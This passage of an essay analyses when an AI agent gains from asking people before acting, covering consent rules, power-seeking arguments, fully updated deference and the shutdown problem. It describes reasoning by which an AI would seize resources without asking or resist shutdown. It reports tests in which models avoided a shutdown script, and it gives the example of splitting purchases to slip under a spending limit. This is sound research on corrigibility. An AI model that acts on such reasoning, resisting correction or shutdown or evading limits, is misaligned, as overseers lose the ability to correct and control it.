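The agent can't simply ignore what it learns. Bradley and Steele explain why by comparing the agent to a committee whose members each believe in a different division of the marbles. Each member would like to know the urn if they alone chose the bet afterwards. But they all foresee that the committee will disagree and decline the bet, so they would rather bet now.

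Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if, under every probability in the set, some other option ranks higher. They prove that an agent following this rule never has to refuse free information or pay to avoid it, though in some cases it may do either. They argue that no plausible rule for agents with sets of probabilities does better. This is a weak guarantee for a designer who wants an AI to ask, because the rule always allows asking but doesn't always require it.

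The last agent in the table maximizes expected utility but suspects it won't always handle evidence correctly. It thinks that if it learns the urn is Y, there is a 10% chance it will misjudge the odds and decline a bet worth 0.6. Learning which urn it has therefore lowers its expected utility by 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.03. Neth argues that real AI agents should have such doubts. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so they can at best approximate it, and any physical system can malfunction. However small the doubt, the agent should refuse free information in some decisions.

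The doubt removes the guarantee but often makes little practical difference. With a 0.1% chance of misjudging the odds instead of 10%, the agent would lose 0.0003 by learning the urn. It would turn down an answer worth 8 only if it expected to lose more than 8 through its mistakes. An agent with any of these habits should calculate the value of asking from the choices it will actually make after each answer, even if those choices don't maximize expected utility. The result can be negative.

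### When other people know what you know

In a game, where the outcome depends on other people's choices, information can hurt even an agent that handles it perfectly. Suppose two farmers, Anna and Ben, know that exactly one of their crops will fail, and that either is equally likely to. A full harvest is worth 10 to its owner, half a harvest 8, and no harvest 0. If they agree to share the surviving harvest, each gets 8 for certain, compared with an expected 5 if they don't.

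Now suppose Anna looks at a perfect forecast before they make the agreement, and Ben sees her do it. Anna will want to share only if her own crop is going to fail. If she offers to share, Ben therefore knows that his crop is safe, and he refuses. Both farmers average 5 again. Anna could ignore the forecast, but Ben couldn't know that she had.

If Anna looked in secret, she could expect 9, because she would share when her crop was going to fail and keep 10 when it wasn't. The information is useful to her, and the harm comes from Ben's reaction to her having it. Good's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes learning leaves the consequences of each action unchanged. An agent whose questions are visible to others has to include their reactions in the calculation.

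### Asking for more than information

A question with no information value may still be worth asking for other reasons. A surgeon who is certain that a patient will agree to an operation still needs the patient's consent. Someone who has promised to consult a colleague should do so, even if the colleague's opinion is predictable. Consulting the people affected by a risky decision also gives them a part in making it, which matters to them if the outcome is bad.

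Tang and colleagues separate these effects from information value. Their model divides the value of asking into the immediate effect of the exchange and the improvement in later decisions. Their measure of pure information value is the second part minus the burden of asking. It can't be positive if the answer doesn't change the agent's beliefs, what it has permission to do, or the value of its later actions. They note that such a question may still have value as a courtesy, a commitment or part of a relationship.

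Permission matters most because it changes which actions are available. Suppose Rob is sure that the hotel is worth between 0 and 100 to Alice, with an average of 50, but he may not spend her money without her consent. Asking whether she would like the hotel could not change his choice. Asking whether he may book it is worth 50 if she is certain to agree, because without her consent he can only do nothing.

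In the model, a record of permissions changes only when the system has verified that the user has given, altered or withdrawn consent. The agent can't treat a prediction that the user would agree as consent, however confident it is. It can't take an action without permission, whatever the action's expected utility, but it may still ask for permission.

A designer could instead put these considerations into the utility function, for example by subtracting 100 whenever the agent acts without consent. In an emergency, when waiting for a reply would lose 5,000, the agent would then act and accept the penalty. But it would do the same if it wrongly believed that its plan was worth a million and that waiting would lose 1% of that. A fixed penalty therefore has the least influence when the agent thinks the stakes are highest. Tang and colleagues reject a penalty because a large enough expected benefit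 can always outweigh it.

Rewarding consent directly also gives the agent a reason to phrase its questions so that people say yes. Neth raises the related worry that Rob's proposal might change what Alice wants, and that Rob might have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy.

### A fixed rule to ask

The alternative is a rule requiring the agent to ask before certain actions, such as spending more than a set amount or deleting files. The rule doesn't depend on the agent's probabilities, so it still applies when the agent is overconfident or has left out the true hypothesis. It also lets people rely on the agent in advance. Alice may be willing to leave Rob with her credit card because he has promised to ask before any large purchase. She would have less reason to do so if he asked only when he calculated that asking was worthwhile.

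A rule also makes the agent ask questions that it has good reason to skip. Suppose a rule covers 1,000 of an agent's actions, and each question lowers utility by 0.1, for a total of 100. A bad action lowers utility by 1,000, and the agent estimates that one action in 100,000 is bad. If that estimate is right, the questions prevent an expected loss of only 10. If the true rate is a hundred times higher, they prevent an expected loss of 1,000. A designer who considers only these two possibilities should impose the rule if the chance of the higher rate is more than about 9%.

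This calculation assumes the person stops every bad action. If she stops only half of them, the chance of overconfidence must be above 19% to justify the rule. If she stops only 14%, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the chance must be above 71%. A rule that covers too many actions can tire her, so that she stops fewer of the bad ones. It can also do harm in an emergency if she can't be reached.

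The rule must also require the agent to obey the answer, or an agent like Rob can ask, be refused and act anyway. By the agent's own calculation, obeying may be worse than acting alone, because people sometimes refuse good actions. The designer can accept that loss in exchange for protection against errors in the agent's probabilities, but the agent's calculation will show no benefit from it.

How the designer defines the actions that the rule covers also matters. Besides permission, Tang and colleagues require that the probability of a severe loss stay below a fixed limit. The agent estimates that probability from its own beliefs, so an overconfident agent may pass the test when it should not. A spending limit doesn't have this weakness, because anyone can check the price of a hotel. But it is easier to evade, since an agent that may spend up to 100 without asking could make two bookings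 of 90. The designer would have to limit total spending and decide over what period to count it.

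## When every hypothesis about human values favours gaining power

A rule that an agent must ask matters most when the agent's own calculation gives it no reason to ask. Some AI safety researchers argue that an AI deciding whether to gain power would be in that position, even if its only aim were to do what is best for people. Power here means control of money, computers, factories or anything else that helps an agent get things done. It includes staying switched on, because an AI that is off can't do anything.

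### The argument step by step

1. The AI chooses the action with the highest expected utility, averaged over its hypotheses about what people want.
2. Under every one of those hypotheses, gaining power is better than not gaining it.
3. Gaining power is therefore optimal whichever hypothesis is true, so no answer can change the AI's choice.
4. Asking people about the choice is therefore worth nothing, and if asking has any cost, the AI will gain power without asking.

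The last two steps follow from the exact condition for a worthless question. Philosophers dispute the claim that power is better under every hypothesis. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* challenges the underlying idea that power is useful for many different goals.

That idea is called instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that some things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. More money, for example, would help both someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to build a cathedral. But the argument here needs power to be better under every hypothesis that the AI considers possible, and a wide range of goals might not cover them all.

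*Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf* presents the same agreement as an advantage. If people with very different values all benefit from goals such as earning money, an AI can help a person without first learning exactly what they value. Here, though, the person ends up with the power. If Rob earns money for Alice and hands it over, she can spend it as she likes even if he has misjudged her tastes, but if he keeps it to spend on her behalf, his mistakes affect what he buys.

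### Four hypotheses

Suppose an AI can either take control of large resources or refrain, and has four hypotheses about what people want. Under the last, the "disaster hypothesis", people would be far worse off if an AI held that much power.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Gain resources | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 10 | 4 |
| B | 0.33 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 0.33 | 9 | 3 |
| Disaster | 0.01 | −100 | 5 |

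Gaining resources has an expected utility of 0.33 × (10 + 8 + 9) − 0.01 × 100 = 7.91, compared with 4.01 for refraining, so the AI's best guess is to gain them. If it first learned which hypothesis was true, it would refrain under the disaster hypothesis, and people would get 5 instead of −100. That knowledge is therefore worth 0.01 × 105 = 1.05.

If we remove the disaster hypothesis and divide its probability equally among the others, gaining resources is worth 9 on average and refraining is worth 4. The AI is just as unsure which of A, B and C is true, but it would gain resources under all of them, so learning the truth is worth nothing.

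The next table varies the probability of the disaster hypothesis and keeps the other three equally likely.

| Probability of disaster hypothesis | Best guess | Value of learning the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gain | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Gain | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | Gain | 0.105 |
| 1% | Gain | 1.05 |
| 5% | Refrain | 4.75 |

If the AI gives the disaster hypothesis a probability above about 4.5%, it refrains unless people tell it to go ahead. Below that, it would gain resources if it couldn't ask, and how much it would give up to ask depends entirely on that hypothesis. At 0.1%, it goes ahead without asking if asking means giving up 0.2 or more.

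Unreliable answers make this worse. If people wrongly answer a question about gaining resources with the same probability in every case, an AI that assigns a 1% probability to the disaster hypothesis should obey a refusal only if that error rate is below 17.5%. If the AI assigns the hypothesis a 0.1% probability, the limit falls to about 2%.

If the disaster hypothesis is true but the AI has left it out of its calculation, people lose 105 when the AI gains resources. The calculation wouldn't reveal this loss, because its result is the same whether the hypothesis is true or false.

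### The colour of the paperclips

An AI may ask people many questions but never the one that matters. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this with a dialogue in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). People have built an AI that tries to satisfy their preferences, and it plans to fill the universe with paperclips in their favourite colour. Horrified, they decide to shut it down. They tell it that it should want this too, because it isn't sure which colour they like, and a universe that people shape for themselves will probably contain a lot of it. The AI asks what their favourite colour is, they answer red, and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

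Suppose the AI thinks the favourite colour is blue with probability 0.5, red with probability 0.3 and yellow with probability 0.2. Paperclips have a utility of 10 in the right colour and 0 in any other. Guessing blue has an expected utility of 5, and learning the colour first raises this to 10, so asking about it is worth 5. Asking whether people want paperclips at all is worth nothing, because they do under all three hypotheses.

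The people's case for shutting down also depends on the AI not knowing the colour. Suppose the AI expects a universe shaped by people to be worth 7, compared with 5 if it guesses the colour. It would then accept shutdown if guessing were the only alternative. But if it can ask about the colour before making the paperclips, it expects 10.

Frequent questions about details are no evidence that an AI would defer on the main choice. This AI might ask about the colour, shade, size and finish and follow every answer exactly, but it would do so because the answers help it make better paperclips. A supervisor who read a log of its questions might still be reassured. A small trial wouldn't show whether the AI would defer either, because an AI with an order for one box of paperclips would ask about the colour and deliver what the customer wanted.

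*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a blog post from December 2025, compares this kind of problem to building a cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake. The builders can fix every leak they find there, but the ship will have to survive storms at sea after ten years of wear. The post predicts that engineers who improve an AI by fixing its visible faults will run out of them before they reach the most serious faults.

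### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains in general terms why the AI in the dialogue won't accept shutdown. It discusses a plan for making AI corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or turn it off. The designers leave the AI uncertain about its own goal and have it believe that people know more about that goal than it does. If people try to shut it down, it should cooperate, concluding that they have seen a mistake.

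In Arbital's example, the AI has three possible utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, each with probability 1/3. It begins to pursue U₁, then sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button and concludes that U₁ is wrong. U₂ and U₃ now have probability 1/2 each. The AI can continue with U₁, switch to U₂ or U₃, pursue the average of the two, or shut down and leave people to pursue what they want. It prefers shutting down when

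½U₂(m) + ½U₃(m) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃).

Here m is the outcome the AI would bring about by pursuing the average. The outcomes v₂ and v₃ are those people would bring about themselves if U₂ or U₃, respectively, were right.

Suppose the AI can achieve 10 under one function only by achieving 0 under the other, and a compromise yields 5 under both. If people can achieve 7 under whichever function is right, the AI should shut down, even though it is better at pursuing a known goal. The case for shutting down becomes stronger with more hypotheses. If there were a hundred equally likely goals and the AI divided its effort among them, it might achieve only a hundredth of what was possible under each one, and shutting down would be better if people could do even slightly more than that.

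The case for shutting down assumes that no single outcome is nearly the best under every hypothesis. If one were, Arbital points out, the AI could choose it. Suppose one outcome were worth at least 9.9 under both functions, and the best possible were worth 10. Asking which function was right could then be worth no more than 0.1, and the AI would do better to bring about that outcome itself than to leave people to achieve 7. The argument about power has the same form, except that there the hypotheses agree about a way to reach an outcome instead of the outcome itself.

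But Arbital also considers an option missing from the plan, in which the AI avoids being shut down, learns as much as it can about its goal, and then pursues the goal as it understands it.

| Option | If U₂ is right | If U₃ is right | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue U₂ | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Compromise | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Shut down | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stay on, learn, then act | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The two hypotheses disagree completely about what the AI should make, but staying on is best under both, so the AI has no reason to ask whether it should stay on. The AI doesn't have to learn perfectly. If it would identify the right function with probability q and otherwise achieve 0, staying on is better whenever q is above 0.7.

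The AI can work this out before it has learned anything, so it has a reason to resist shutdown now. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be no more corrigible than if it had started with the utility function it will end up with. This difficulty is called the problem of "fully updated deference". An AI that defers only because it still has something to learn will stop deferring once it has finished learning.

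If the AI is still uncertain after learning everything it can, that uncertainty wouldn't make it defer, because it would act on the average of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. If it can never tell whether U₂ or U₃ is right and gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it will pursue 0.6U₂ + 0.4U₃ as if that were its only goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about standard models of decision-making, in which an agent that can't learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if the average reward were the true one.

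Arbital considers whether designers could remove an AI's incentive to stay on by making it believe that it can't learn its goal by watching people. However, the AI defers only if it expects people's behaviour to serve whichever utility function is right, and that behaviour would show which one it is. If people instead behaved in a way that suited every remaining function, their behaviour would reveal nothing, but the AI could probably find something that suited all the functions even better.

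Designers also can't count on correcting the AI's prior later. Changing the prior would change the final goal the AI arrives at, so the AI would have the same reason to resist as an AI with a fixed goal has to resist a new one.

None of this would matter if the AI's prior led it to the right goal, because people would then have no need to shut it down. According to Arbital, no formal proposal for such a prior had survived criticism as of 2017. Arbital suggests exploring an AI that expects its reasoning about its goal to be wrong even after allowing for that possibility. It compares this to the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which a man must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo after Death, who predicts people very well, has told him that whichever he chooses will be fatal. Arbital leaves open whether any theory of how to decide in that puzzle would help.

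### Russell and Yudkowsky in 2022

Alexander hoped his post would start a debate between Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Astral Codex Ten published a short exchange between them.

Russell objected that the paperclip AI is completely certain of something false. This could happen only if its designers had given it a prior in which people want paperclips in one of three colours and every other possibility has probability zero. In his proposal, the AI starts with a weak prior and gradually converges on what people want. As long as it can still learn more, it will choose cautious actions, ask permission and keep observing.

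Russell also appealed to the off-switch game. Whatever its plan, the AI does best to announce it and let a person stop it, unless it is already certain what the person will decide, in which case it is indifferent between asking and not asking. Russell applied this to the option of staying on to learn. He saw no problem with continuing to observe if that is guaranteed to be harmless. But if the AI is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it can't be certain that people will let it continue, and the argument for staying on regardless no longer works.

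Yudkowsky replied that an AI will stop investigating, even with doubts remaining, when it no longer expects to find evidence that would settle them, or, in his words, when "information value has dropped below cost of information". It can foresee this point and will defend itself before reaching it. He worries that, under any learning rule anyone knows how to state, the average of the remaining hypotheses will be far from true human values when the AI stops investigating. An AI that maximized this average would destroy everything people value.

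The four-hypothesis example shows how both men can be right about the calculation. When the disaster hypothesis has a probability of 0.1%, learning the truth is worth 0.105, so the AI isn't indifferent to it. But if investigating further takes 0.2 off the result, the AI will stop and gain the resources. It would still have some doubt, and if the disaster hypothesis were true, the result would be −100.

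Indifference is also a weak safeguard. An AI that is indifferent to asking has no reason either to disable its off switch or to keep it working, so any delay or chance of a mistaken refusal is enough to make it prefer not to ask.

Russell then considered a prior that excludes the true utility function but includes one that is almost as good. He argued that if pursuing that function gave people at least 99.9% of the best possible outcome, they would still probably be far better off than if they had relied on their own efforts. But Alexander thinks the AI would resist shutdown even if its utility function differed from the true one by only 0.1%. The two figures may measure different things. Russell's 0.1% is the most people would lose, which is small by definition, while a small error in the AI's description of what people want could make them lose much more. For example, an AI might account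 for everything people want except the freedom to make their own choices.

Russell and Yudkowsky agree that finding a rule for learning human values is easier than writing the values down. Russell compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody could guess the answer, but someone could write an algorithm to calculate it and prove the algorithm correct. Yudkowsky accepted that a learning rule is progress towards an AI with the right goal. But he thinks it does nothing to make an AI accept shutdown, because an AI with a faulty rule would not let its designers correct the rule.

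Alexander did not feel qualified to judge between them. He thought Yudkowsky was right if the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct, and that Russell was right if it couldn't.

### How narrow the margins are

Shah, who made the argument about waiting a thousand years to learn one bit, accepts that an AI of the kind Russell proposes wouldn't always let people turn it off. He doesn't find this troubling in itself. An angry toddler may wish its parents were dead, but parents who want what is best for the toddler won't grant the wish.

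He worries that the AI may have the wrong model, either of what people might want or of how their behaviour reflects it. He thinks assistance games may have very narrow safety margins, because even a slight error in the model of behaviour might end in catastrophe. But he doubts that such an error is easy to make, because there is a great deal of evidence that people don't want to be murdered.

In the example with four hypotheses, a small error in the AI's estimate of how often people make mistakes can lead it to ignore a refusal it should obey. With the disaster hypothesis at 0.1%, the AI should obey a refusal if people's error rate is below about 2%. If the true rate is 1% but the AI estimates 3%, it will ignore the refusal, even if its hypotheses and utilities are correct.

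In a discussion with Shah, another participant pointed out that an AI could also go wrong by treating people's actions as a direct guide to what they want. Few people will spend today writing a program to bring about a humane utopia, but this doesn't show that they wouldn't want one. Shah replied that a realistic AI would also learn from what people say, and people can tell it that they don't want to be enslaved. Not everything they say is true, but he thought it plausible that a model built with enough care would lead to an acceptable outcome. Ideally, designers would use the AI's abilities to improve the model while they can still turn the AI off.

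If narrow margins were the only objection, Shah would want a large part of the field to work on assistance games while others looked for approaches with wider margins. He doesn't work on them himself, mainly because today's training methods select a program that performs well on the training examples, and nobody knows how to make sure that the program keeps and updates a list of hypotheses about human values. Alexander made a similar objection in his post. Russell answered that it applies only to systems based on deep learning, and that future AI might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program.

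### A request to stop as evidence

The argument about power concerns an AI that hasn't heard from anyone. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers what should happen when people ask the AI to stop. His example is his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The dog's preference before the command doesn't show what it will do afterwards. Similarly, an AI that prefers to stay on may prefer to shut down once someone has asked it to.

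A request to stop is evidence of danger, because people who urgently ask an AI to stop probably have reason to think it is about to do something terrible. Thorstad argues that the AI should therefore consider catastrophe more likely, and that many AIs would then prefer to shut down because a catastrophe would be so bad.

How strong the evidence must be depends on the probability the AI initially gives the disaster hypothesis. In the example with four hypotheses, the AI refrains once it gives that hypothesis a probability above about 4.5%. The next table shows how many times more likely the request must be if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

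| Prior probability of disaster hypothesis | Request must be more likely by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 48 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 48,000 |
| 0 | No factor is enough |

A refusal from someone who is wrong 2% of the time multiplies the odds by 49, which is just enough for an AI that starts at 0.1%. An AI that starts at one in a million would need refusals from three such people whose mistakes are independent.

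The comments on *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* contain a similar argument. A critic described an AI that revises its model of what people want whenever they correct it, and asked why that wasn't corrigibility. The post's author answered that the behaviour is corrigible but the mechanism isn't, because the behaviour stops being corrigible after some number of updates. By corrigibility he means that an AI stays correctable even if its designers made mistakes in its goals. The critic replied that a good reasoner always stays open to correction, because enough evidence can overturn any belief. If people gave an AI 30 bits of evidence that it was wrong, a factor of about a billion, it should suspect that its list of hypotheses was incomplete and think of new ones. The author said this wasn't what he had meant, and referred the critic to the problem of fully updated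 deference.

The critic is right about any hypothesis that the AI gives some probability. But an AI can be open to evidence without having any reason to look for it. If it gives the true hypothesis a probability of one in a million, learning the truth is worth 0.0001, so the AI will not ask. Someone has to bring it the evidence before it acts. If the true hypothesis isn't on the AI's list, the AI must invent it, and Bayes' rule provides no way to do that.

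Arbital's option of staying on to learn poses a harder problem for Thorstad. An AI that is asked to stop could drop the plan that alarmed people but still refuse to be turned off, because it expects to do better once it has learned what was wrong. Thorstad would have to answer that the request is also evidence against staying on. Suppose staying on leads to a disaster worth −100 with probability r and is otherwise worth 10, while shutting down is always worth 7. The AI should then shut down if r is above about 2.7%. A small doubt about its own future conduct would therefore be enough, but it would have to be a doubt about what it will do after it has finished learning, and the AI in Arbital's example has no such doubt.

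Thorstad also questions whether an AI will seek power just because power would help with one of its goals. An AI may have several goals, and one of them may be to respect people's wishes. In the example, suppose taking control without permission lowers utility by 4 under hypotheses A, B and C. Gaining resources is then worth 6, 4 and 5, while refraining is still worth 4, 5 and 3. Refraining is now better under B but not under A or C, so learning the truth is worth a third of a unit, even without the disaster hypothesis. If the loss were greater than 6, refraining would be best under all three.

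Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that tested whether language models would allow themselves to be shut down. Thirteen models solved a series of maths problems, and partway through they learned that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and answered further questions between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting if the instructions explained how to comply or why the shutdown was happening.

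For most of these models, then, information about what people wanted changed the choice, which couldn't happen if every hypothesis favoured staying on. But Thorstad notes that nothing in the task would have caused significant harm. The models also had little to gain by staying on, beyond finishing some maths problems, so the test can't show how an AI would respond if it expected to gain a lot.

A different approach is to design an AI that doesn't care how long it runs. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents to have preferences only between courses of action of the same length, so that no hypothesis could favour staying on. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents in this way to collect coins on a grid. They rewarded each agent for collecting as many coins as it could in the time it had, and for being equally likely to have a short run or a long one. They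 measured the second property by the entropy of the run's length.

Thorstad objects that this makes the agents less useful. In his example, an agent can collect coins for two steps, or press a button and collect them for five. The trained agent chooses at random, no matter how many more coins it could collect in the longer run. An AI that ignored the benefits of staying on would do so even when people wanted it to stay on.

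### Where the disagreement lies

Nobody in this debate disputes that a question is worthless if every hypothesis recommends the same action. Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether designers can give an AI a prior that keeps the true hypothesis probable enough for people's objections to matter. Russell thinks a weak prior would do this, but didn't specify one in the exchange. Yudkowsky thinks every rule anyone can state would fail, but didn't show this for every rule.

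Thorstad argues that those who expect AI to resist need to show that it would be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even after people had stated them emphatically. He accepts that AI won't always do what we want, but thinks this is far from causing a catastrophe after urgent warnings.

Human writing contains many objections to machines taking control, so AI systems that learn from it are unlikely to lack the disaster hypothesis entirely. This supports Shah's doubt that a model could easily miss something so obvious. But the argument about power doesn't require the hypothesis to be missing. An AI that gave it a probability of one in a million could describe people's objections accurately and still calculate that it wasn't worth asking whether they applied.
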